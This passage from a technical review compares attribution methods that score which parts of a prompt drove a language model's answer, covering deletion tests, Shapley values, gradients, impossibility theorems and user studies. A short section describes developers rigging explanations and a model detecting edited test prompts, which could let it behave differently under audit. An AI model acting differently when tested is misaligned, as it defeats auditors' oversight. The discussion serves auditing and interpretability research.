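Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared PartitionSHAP, from the SHAP library, with three methods from their own MExGen framework: C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out. Four models wrote news summaries (XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail) or answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs (SQuAD), with 500 or 1,000 examples for each pair of model and dataset. For each method, they deleted the text it scored highest first, up to 20% of the tokens, and recorded how much the target score fell. The table gives the area under the curve of that fall against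 the share of tokens deleted, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Model | Leave-one-out | C-LIME | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.2 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
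| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 60.2 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 58.8 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

The target is the log probability for DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large, but SHAP's text similarity for the other two models, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Dividing an area by 20 gives the average fall over the curve. For DistilBART on XSUM, the log probability per output token fell by an average of 0.68 with C-LIME's ranking and 0.47 with PartitionSHAP's.

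PartitionSHAP came last in seven of the eight rows. It won the other, CNN/Daily Mail with Flan-UL2, though the MExGen methods were ahead there for the first 5% of tokens. PartitionSHAP had at least as many queries as either C-LIME or L-SHAP, but it divides the text into its own spans of tokens, while MExGen scored sentences first and then phrases or words. Part of the gap may come from this difference in units. C-LIME's lead over Captum's version of LIME is better evidence about the scoring itself, since both methods scored the same units.

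Leave-one-out came close to the more elaborate methods. Its area was 90% of the best MExGen result for DistilBART on CNN/Daily Mail and 95% to 100% in the other seven rows, even though it uses one query per unit and C-LIME uses five to ten. With the larger models, this closeness is partly a result of the setup, because C-LIME split only the sentences with the highest leave-one-out scores.

Stopping the test at 20% also favors leave-one-out. In the earlier example, two of the four sentences repeat one fact, the other two are both needed for a second fact, and losing either fact lowers the target score by 6. Leave-one-out ranks the two complementary sentences first, and deleting in that order gives cumulative falls of 6, 6, 6 and 12. Shapley values tie all four sentences, so the deletions could start with the repeated pair, which gives 0, 6, 12 and 12. Both orders average 7.5 over the whole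 curve, but over the first half leave-one-out averages 6 and this Shapley order averages 3. The close results are therefore good evidence that leave-one-out finds the text whose removal does the most immediate damage, but weaker evidence about prompts that contain repeated information.

In some tests, C-LIME with BERTScore as its target did better than PartitionSHAP with log probabilities, even though the tests measured the fall in log probability. This is encouraging for users who have access only to the generated text.

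### Asking the model to rank its own input

An alternative that takes much less computation is to ask the model which parts of the prompt mattered. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units of each article, had the model rank them by importance to its summary, and then ran the same deletion test.

| Dataset | Model | Target | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
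| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

With log probability, C-LIME's area was at least twice that of Granite's own ranking. The gap was much smaller with BARTScore, and on CNN/Daily Mail the ranking by DeepSeek-V3, the larger model, tied with leave-one-out. C-LIME had an advantage because it used the same target as the test, while the model's ranking had no particular target. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller still with current models. Asking a model for its own ranking takes one query and is a reasonable way to choose which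 passages to delete first, but the ranking doesn't show how large each passage's effect is or whether it is positive or negative.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found a similar pattern on two classification tasks. The words that models picked when asked were generally less faithful than those picked by attention or gradients, but they usually agreed better with the words people had marked. On short medical biographies, the F1 score for overlap with people's words was up to 59 out of 100 for Llama-3-8B's own choices, 39 for input times gradient and 22 for random words.

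A comparison based on changed predictions can fail if the model gives the same label whatever the input. Some open models did this on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Masking words never changed the label, so no ranking could look faithful. Fine-tuning the models on the task improved the faithfulness of both kinds of explanation. It is therefore worth checking that a model can do the task before comparing attributions.

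### What practitioners preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company. Each person saw three of ten news articles, with DistilBART summaries and highlighting from different methods, and made seven pairwise comparisons.

When asked which version better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% of participants chose BERTScore and 35% chose log probability. Overall, 64% preferred BERTScore and 31% preferred log probability. Participants rated C-LIME above L-SHAP for both fidelity (p = 0.011) and preference (p = 0.007).

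These choices differ from the deletion test results. In those tests, C-LIME and L-SHAP performed almost equally, with L-SHAP slightly ahead on the same model and dataset, and log probability gave the most reliable rankings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that using only a model's text output may sometimes be no worse, but the survey supports this only for how convincing the highlighting looks. They acknowledge that the survey measures how people perceive the explanations and not necessarily their fidelity, which the deletion tests measure more directly.

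### Gradients, attention and token replacement

Huang and Chan compared gradient methods with attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent, but not with LIME or Shapley sampling. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of film reviews (IMDb and SST2), biographies (WikiBio), yes/no questions (BoolQ) and questions about short stories (TellMeWhy). Their soft tests keep the same expected share of the text for every method. On these models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on comprehensiveness, but no method led consistently on sufficiency.

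They found similar results with Llama-3.1-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one GPU. The first two columns below show the 70B model's results averaged over all five datasets. The last two show results from the older deletion and insertion tests with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the film reviews and BoolQ. Those tests count how often the predicted class flips, so a higher number is better for deletion and a lower number is better for insertion.

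| Method | Sufficiency (70B) | Comprehensiveness (70B) | Deletion (8B) | Insertion (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
| Saliency | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Input times gradient | 0.595 | 0.372 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
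| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| ReAGent | – | – | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

A different method leads each column. For sufficiency on the 70B model, integrated gradients led on two datasets, saliency on two and attention on one. All the methods clearly beat random scores on that measure, but on comprehensiveness random scores did slightly better than integrated gradients, input times gradient and DeepLIFT.

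The ranking of methods also depends on the task. In the deletion test on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, saliency and integrated gradients did worse than random scores. On BoolQ, the four best methods were saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input times gradient. A user who had tested the methods on only one of these tasks would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Grad-ELLM's results are probably somewhat inflated, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they then used to judge it. They also put integrated gradients at a disadvantage by using only 16 points on its path. When they held the model's original attention weights fixed, saliency, input times gradient and DeepLIFT had the three best sufficiency averages on both smaller models.

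In an earlier version of the paper, which used three random masks per setting instead of 15, random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM on sufficiency with Llama, and every method on comprehensiveness with Mistral. The current version concludes that random scores perform poorly. Since the results changed this much between versions, a difference in the second decimal place is a poor reason to choose a method.

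Attention is the strongest candidate for a fast first filter. It came first or second on both 70B measures and took 0.31 seconds per film review with Llama-3.1-8B, about as long as Grad-ELLM.

### ReAGent's results from 2024

ReAGent's results in the table are near random, but it did much better in tests by Zhao and Shan, who introduced it. In 2024, they compared it with LIME, input times gradient, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and three kinds of attention score. They used six older models, from GPT-2 and OPT versions with about 350 million parameters to OPT-6.7B. Averaged over the models, ReAGent had the best soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness on all three datasets.

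The search budget may explain much of the contrast. Zhao and Shan's runs averaged between 108 and 364 steps, depending on the model, before they met the stopping condition. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent to 32 steps to keep the computation manageable. Since ReAGent starts from random scores, stopping it early could leave its final scores close to the initial ones. The 2024 results are also problematic because the soft tests did not yet control how much text each method kept.

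This older study is also one of the few to compare LIME with gradient methods on the same generators. Each result is the logarithm of a method's score divided by the random score, so 0 means no better than random. Integrated gradients beat LIME in five of the six averages, one for each combination of three datasets and two measures. LIME's results varied greatly between model families. Its soft comprehensiveness was 3.47 on GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, about the same as integrated gradients at 3.44, but −1.48 on OPT-6.7B, where integrated gradients scored 0.13.

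Zhao and Shan's test with a suggestive word and an irrelevant sentence in each prompt does not depend on soft masking. Another method, a greedy search for the smallest sufficient set of tokens, fixed how many top tokens to check. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 model in the study:

| Method | Top tokens include the suggestive word | Top tokens avoid the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
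| GradientSHAP | 100% | 59% |
| Integrated gradients | 99% | 50% |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 94% | 71% |
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% |
| Input times gradient | 47% | 47% |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights from successive layers. It avoided the irrelevant sentence most often but missed the suggestive word in most prompts. Simple averages of attention did as well as ReAGent with a small fraction of the computation.

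### Probabilistic attribution beside LIME and gradients

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* compares probabilistic attribution, which averages over possible replacement tokens, with LIME, occlusion, ReAGent, input times gradient and GradientSHAP. It tests them on six small generative models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, using infidelity, a deletion test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In most cases, probabilistic attribution was better than the other methods or close to them.

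The evidence is thin because it comes from only seven prompts. One was the question of which year Albert Einstein visited Mars, which has no right answer for the scores to explain. The deletion test also replaced tokens instead of removing them, which probably favors a method that averages over replacements. The paper suggests using probabilistic attribution as a reference for tuning faster methods, since it has no settings of its own. That would be reasonable for finding out what a token adds to the rest of the prompt. But it would be a poor reference for the word "not" in the sentence about Marie Curie, because it scores that word near zero.

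Some recent comparisons still use classifiers. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compares integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT model that classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative. Integrated gradients looked the most stable, while SHAP varied from run to run. But the comparison was qualitative, and Kancharla judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed plausible, so it gives little guidance for generated text.

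### Pairings without a test

The main comparisons on generators cover these combinations:

| Study | Regression on random masks | Shapley values | Removing one unit | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | C-LIME, LIME | L-SHAP, PartitionSHAP | Yes | No |
| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | ContextCite | Kernel SHAP's weights | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | ContextCite | Sampled orders | Yes | Saliency |
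| Zhao and Shan | LIME | No | No | Three methods |
| *Probabilistic Attribution* | LIME | No | Yes | Two methods |
| Huang and Chan | No | No | Value Zeroing | Five methods |

None of the six comparisons includes RISE, CP-LRP or AttnLRP. Other studies provide evidence that AttnLRP beats plain gradients, but these six cannot show whether it would also beat ContextCite or C-LIME on the same answers. New methods add to the gaps. For example, in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) propose using second derivatives for decoder-only models because they consider linear approximations too crude for text generation.

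The missing comparison with RISE is easy to run on one's own prompts. ContextCite and RISE can both use masks that keep each sentence with 50% probability, so anyone who has saved the masks and target scores from a ContextCite run can compute centred RISE scores without querying the model again. They can then delete the top sentences from each ranking and compare the results. The rankings should differ mainly when there are few masks.

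### Choosing by question, access and budget

The choice of method depends first on the available access to the model, then mostly on the question the explanation should answer. AttnLRP needs the model's weights, and ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer. Leave-one-out, C-LIME and Shapley sampling can work with any target score, including the similarity between two texts. The computing requirements below are for explaining one generated answer.

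| Question | Access | Input | First choice | Approximate cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would the answer change without this sentence? | Text only or better | Up to about 50 sentences | Leave-one-out | 41 queries for 40 sentences | Repeated facts look unimportant |
| Which phrases inside the key sentences matter? | Text only or better | An article | C-LIME | 5 to 10 queries per unit | Misses facts with several copies |
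| Which few sentences led to this statement? | Probability of a fixed answer | Up to a few hundred sentences | ContextCite | 32 to 256 queries | Misses facts with many copies |
| How should the whole effect be divided? | Text only or better | Up to about 40 units | Shapley values from 100 orders | 3,900 queries for 40 sentences | High cost; result depends on the units |
| Which documents should be examined first? | Text only or better | Several documents | Leave-one-out on documents, then sentences | 60 queries for ten documents of 20 sentences | Skips documents that repeat each other |
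| Which passage carried a planted instruction? | Text only or better | Hundreds of passages | Each passage alone, then TracLLM | 200 queries for 200 passages, then about 1,200 | The first step misses text that works only in combination |
| Why this token and not another? | Weights | Whatever fits in memory | AttnLRP on the difference between two logits | One forward and one backward pass | Scores may not match the effect of removal |
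| Do sentences repeat or complete each other? | Probability of a fixed answer | Up to about 100 sentences | ProxySPEX | 430 to 1,700 queries for 40 sentences | Mask tokens may be unnatural input |

Leave-one-out is the best starting point for explaining most single answers. In the MExGen tests, it lost only a few percent of the area under the curve while using a fraction of the queries. Deleting all the low-scoring sentences together is a useful check for its main weakness. If the answer stays the same, a method that uses more queries is unlikely to change the explanation much. If the answer changes, some of those sentences probably repeat or complete each other, and random masks that remove half the prompt are worth the extra queries.

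Text-only access can multiply the number of queries when the model samples its answers. Generating ten answers per prompt raises the total for a 40-sentence article from 41 queries to 410. Scoring paragraphs first then makes sense, even for an article that would otherwise be short enough to score by sentence.

When attention weights are used to select which passages to remove from a very long prompt, selecting an irrelevant passage adds only one extra query. Failing to select an important one is a bigger problem, so the unselected passages also need to be deleted as a group to check whether any of them mattered.

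Someone who needs scores for thousands of answers should first test the methods that need less compute against removal on a few dozen of them. Those examples should come from the actual task, as Huang and Chan's results on film reviews and BoolQ show. When querying the model repeatedly would take too much compute, a smaller model from the same family can compute leave-one-out scores for the large model's answers, as in AttriBoT.

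### Toolkits

Five open-source Python toolkits offer attribution for generated text.

| Toolkit | Methods for generation | Access | Points to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | LIME and versions of SHAP, among others | Log probabilities for LIME | The user defines the units by hand |
| Inseq | Attention, saliency, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, LIME, occlusion, Value Zeroing, ReAGent | A model run locally | Support varies between models |
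| Interpreto | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Sobol, saliency, integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and three methods that use noisy gradients | A Hugging Face model run locally | Default settings change what "saliency" means |
| SHAP | PartitionSHAP | Local model or text only | Separate scores for every output token |
| ICX360 | MExGen's C-LIME, L-SHAP and leave-one-out | Text only or log probabilities | Text-only targets need a second model |

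Captum can score every pair of input and output tokens, and its perturbation methods can treat a name of several tokens as one unit, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found Captum's SHAP versions slow and could not run its LIME on Flan-T5-Large. They also found it hard to work out how the SHAP library handles models that return only text. Their own toolkit, ICX360, is the most direct choice for such models.

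Inseq has the widest choice of methods for comparing token scores, and most of the comparisons in this section used it, but its support varies by model. *Probabilistic Attribution* reports being unable to use Inseq with OLMo models or to run ReAGent on Llama. Huang and Chan did run ReAGent on Llama-3.1-8B through Inseq, so the Llama failure may have been specific to one version or setup.

*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) is a newer library that includes the insertion, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests as well as the explanation methods. It scores words by default but can also score tokens or sentences. Its Sobol method measures how much of the variation in the output comes from masking each unit.

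By default, Interpreto explains logits instead of log probabilities and multiplies gradients by the input. Both settings affect comparisons with other software. A user who asks for saliency without turning off the multiplication gets signed input-times-gradient scores, which can rank the tokens quite differently from Inseq's saliency. Anyone reporting a comparison should therefore give the settings along with the name of the method.

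In December 2025, RISE was on Interpreto's list of planned additions. Implementing RISE for generated text takes only a few lines of code once a program has stored the masks and target scores.

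## What an attribution does and does not show

Scores that have passed the tests still support only some conclusions. These are some readings of the Nobel example, with all three sentences in the prompt:

| Reading | Correct? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Without A and B, "Wilhelm Röntgen" would be far less likely. | Yes | Its probability falls from 37% to 0.005%. |
| Without A alone, it would be somewhat less likely. | Yes | Its probability falls from 37% to 14%. |
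| A's Shapley value is 3.67, so deleting A would lower the log probability by 3.67. | No | The fall is 1. The 3.67 is an average over orders. |
| C's leave-one-out score is 0, so C plays no part. | No | C makes the answer less likely whenever A or B is missing. |
| The model reasoned from A. | No | Swapping A and B leaves every value unchanged, so nothing points to A. |

Each of the two correct readings describes a change to the prompt and its effect on the target score. They hold for this question and this answer, when parts of the prompt are removed by deletion.

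### Joint effects

The leave-one-out scores of A and B add up to 2, but removing both lowers the target's log probability by v(ABC) − v(C) = 9. No pair of scores can predict both the single and double removals, because the single removals require A and B to score 1 each and the double removal requires their scores to add up to 9. The remaining 7 comes from the interaction between A and B. B raises the log probability by 8 when only C is present and by 1 when A is present too, so A's presence reduces B's effect by 7.

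Shapley values hide the same information in another way. Suppose a prompt has only two sentences, P and Q, and compare two models:

| Sentences kept | Either sentence is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| none | −7 | −7 |
| P | −1 | −7 |
| Q | −1 | −7 |
| P, Q | −1 | −1 |

P and Q each have a Shapley value of 3 in both columns, yet deleting P leaves the target score unchanged in the first column and lowers it by 6 in the second. Leave-one-out scores differ between the columns, but in the first they are both zero, as they would be if both sentences were irrelevant.

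The simplest remedy is to report some joint effects alongside the scores. The five highest-scoring units form ten pairs, so deleting each pair in turn takes ten more queries. SPEX automates the search for larger groups.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). They imagine a user who sees only a feature's score and must choose between two descriptions of the model near the input, for example whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases. The theorem covers every method that has both completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

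The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

Under these assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of being right when the first description is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches the limit, so looking at the score can't guarantee that the user will do better.

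If a model has one feature, with input x = 1 and baseline 0, completeness requires that feature's score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope at 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two models have the same score, but raising x increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. The first and third models are identical from x = 0.5 upwards but have different scores. The proof works in much the same way. It preserves the model's behaviour near the input and changes the function further away until the score takes any chosen value. A plain gradient gives the correct slope for all three models, although it is reliable only for small enough changes in the input.

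Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem extends beyond worst-case functions, which training may not produce. First, they prove that in a very simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope for more than a quarter of the models. Second, they trained small networks, none of them language models, on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

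The theorem applies most directly to integrated gradients on token embeddings, which vary continuously. A sentence is either present or absent, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover Shapley values over sentences. But the example of P and Q shows that those values can also be inadequate for answering a simple question about removal.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which covers tabular data, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might behave on other inputs. They conclude that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the function's slope and curvature are guaranteed to stay small. Nobody has such a guarantee for a large language model, so scores for one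 prompt are a poor basis for predicting the model's behaviour on another.

Bilodeau and colleagues' own reply to their theorem is to state the question precisely and query the model. To find out whether the output depends on a feature, one can try n random values of it. The chance of detecting a dependence is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range of the feature and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features, and for ten features together it takes roughly 20,000 queries to pass 90%.

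Questions about removing a particular piece of text take less work. One query beyond the full prompt shows whether "Wilhelm Röntgen" stays likely without A and B, and no theorem prevents this. Deciding which of the 2^d possible removals to try takes much more work. Attribution can still help with that choice despite the theorem, since a score can suggest a removal whose effect a direct query can then test.

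### Why methods disagree

Two methods can give different scores for the same answer without either containing a mistake. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods all fit a linear formula to the model near the input. The methods differ in how they measure the error of the fit and in the neighbourhood, the set of changed inputs on which the formula should match the model.

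| Method | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Inputs with one unit removed |
| LIME | Random masks, with more weight on those close to the original |
| KernelSHAP | Masks, with most weight on very small and very large sets |
| Plain gradient | Infinitely small changes |
| SmoothGrad, an average of gradients | Copies of the input with random noise |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input shrunk by varying amounts |

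In the Nobel example, sentence C scores 0 with leave-one-out, −1.33 with Shapley values and 0.4 with LIME's default settings. Each number comes from fitting the same eight values with different weights. If the effects of the sentences added up, all three methods would agree, apart from sampling error and any penalty. So if the methods use the same target, units and removal rule, a large disagreement is a sign that some units repeat or complete each other.

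A gradient can differ from the other methods' attributions even when the model is linear. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 3, its gradient is 2 and its integrated gradient from zero is 6. The gradient is the effect of raising the feature by one unit, and the integrated gradient is the effect of raising it from zero to 3.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well a linear formula fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear formula for all inputs. They illustrate this with a network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. For each method, they changed the features it ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out and integrated gradients did best when the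 researchers set those features to zero. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when they added random noise instead.

So the choice of test can decide which method scores best. Choosing the neighbourhood that matches the decision at hand makes more sense than averaging the scores of several methods, because each method measures something different and the average would measure none of those things.

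### Truth, memory and computation

A high score is not evidence that a sentence is true. If the target is the wrong answer "Marie Curie", C has a leave-one-out score of 5, because removing C lowers that answer's log probability from −3 to −8. This correctly attributes the error to C, but does not support C's claim.

Scores for the prompt also don't identify the training data behind an answer. When every sentence in the prompt scores near zero, the model may have learned the fact in training, but the scores don't show from which documents.

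Knowledge from training also makes the scores harder to interpret, because it acts like another copy of the fact that can't be deleted. Suppose the Nobel model already gave "Wilhelm Röntgen" a log probability of −1 with no sentences in its context. Adding A might then leave that value unchanged, whether the model took the name from A or from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well methods distinguish values a model took from the retrieved passages from values it remembered. They took answers containing a value from the passages, such as a date, replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value must have used its memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of such claims across six open models, the largest with about 15 billion parameters. The rate depends on how believable the false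 value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at finding these answers. Leave-one-out scores did only slightly better, correctly ranking pairs of one answer from memory and one from the passages 54% to 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Comparing the probability of the disputed token with and without the passages raised the average to 79%. Abbas and colleagues consider even this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what information the model had stored rather than what it used to answer.

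Access to the model's internals may help distinguish recall from reading the context. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear classifier on internal activations to make this distinction, and report F1 scores of up to 0.96 on three open models. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) also compare activations with and without the context, but they state that their method does not certify which source a particular answer used.

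Highlighting can point to the wrong passage. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested this with prompts where the answer shows which passage the model used. One passage places the headquarters of the Welsh football club Newport County in Ankara, so a model that answers "Ankara" must have used it. Integrated gradients and attention did poorly at identifying the passage used in most settings. A method based on the attention heads most involved in using the context did best, but every method became less accurate as the passages grew longer.

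When the input contained two passages, token removal and integrated gradients tended to score the later one higher, while the two attention-based methods scored the earlier one higher. A useful check is to swap the passages and recompute the scores. If the answer stays the same but the high scores move to the other passage, they probably reflect position more than content.

Even a correct score does not show how the model used the text. The model could copy the name from A, or A could help it recall something it learned in training, and both could produce the same fall when A is missing. Similarly, Tan and colleagues point out that an error may come from giving too little weight to relevant text, giving too much weight to irrelevant text, or a bias inside the model. Distinguishing these causes requires examining the model's internal states, and their attempts to do so explained only some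 of the failures.

### Misleading explanations from a developer

A developer that publishes explanations of its own model controls how they are made. It could choose a target, units or a removal rule that makes an unwelcome influence look small. It could also build a model that behaves differently on the altered inputs than on ordinary ones, like the discriminatory classifiers that Kumar and colleagues cite. Günther and colleagues review more work of this kind, including a way to build models whose explanations always look harmless.

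An outside auditor can run its own queries instead of relying on the developer's scores. It can delete the text that supposedly doesn't matter and check whether the answer changes, using altered prompts that read like ordinary ones. This only partly solves the problem, because the auditor can test a limited number of prompts, cannot delete hidden instructions that the developer adds, and may not know whether customers get the same model.

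The model may also detect that a prompt has been altered. In 26% of cases in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B output both the false value and the original one, along with an objection to the source. No one had trained it to evade a test, but a model that can detect edited text could in principle respond to it differently from unedited text.

### Whether highlighting helps people find errors

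Most of the recent user studies test highlighted evidence or written explanations, not scores from LIME, Shapley values or gradients. The results are mixed.

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, asked 12 people to judge whether answers were correct according to a text. A small model trained to find the supporting sentences highlighted them. A version without this training produced worse highlights.

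| Highlights | Average time | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 172 seconds | 84.1% |
| Untrained model | 163 seconds | 77.3% |
| Trained model | 149 seconds | 86.4% |

With so few participants, the small gain in accuracy from good highlights could easily be due to chance. The larger drop with poor highlights is a reason for caution, since people may do better with no highlights than with bad ones.

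In a larger study, *HoT* (2025), models marked the key facts in the question and in their own reasoning, and 63 students judged whether the answers were correct, with or without these marks. With the marks, students took an average of 47 seconds instead of 62 and recognised more of the correct answers (84% against 79%), but they caught fewer of the wrong ones (55% against 72%).

On these figures, the marks raise overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the answers are correct. This is often true in practice, but people can miss more errors even when overall accuracy rises. Among 1,000 answers with 50 errors, they would miss about 23 errors with the marks and 14 without them.

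The kind of help people get also affects how well they check a model's answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked facts that a model had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of these facts were wrong. Participants saw either the full article, three paragraphs found by a standard search method, or a model's explanation of the answer. The paragraphs and the explanations both saved time. Accuracy with the paragraphs was comparable to accuracy with the full article, but people who read the explanations accepted more wrong answers. For complex answers, the full article may still be the better choice.

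Lower trust doesn't necessarily lead to better checking. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links each claim in an answer about research papers to its evidence. The 26 participants in its study trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on the model's answers did not change significantly.

The surveys of attribution scores do not show whether the scores help people find errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked people which highlighting they preferred, and Vitale and colleagues asked how much it helped them understand the output, but neither group counted the errors that people found. A better test would be to plant known errors, as Irons and colleagues did, and count how many of them people find with attribution scores, with simple search results and with the source alone.
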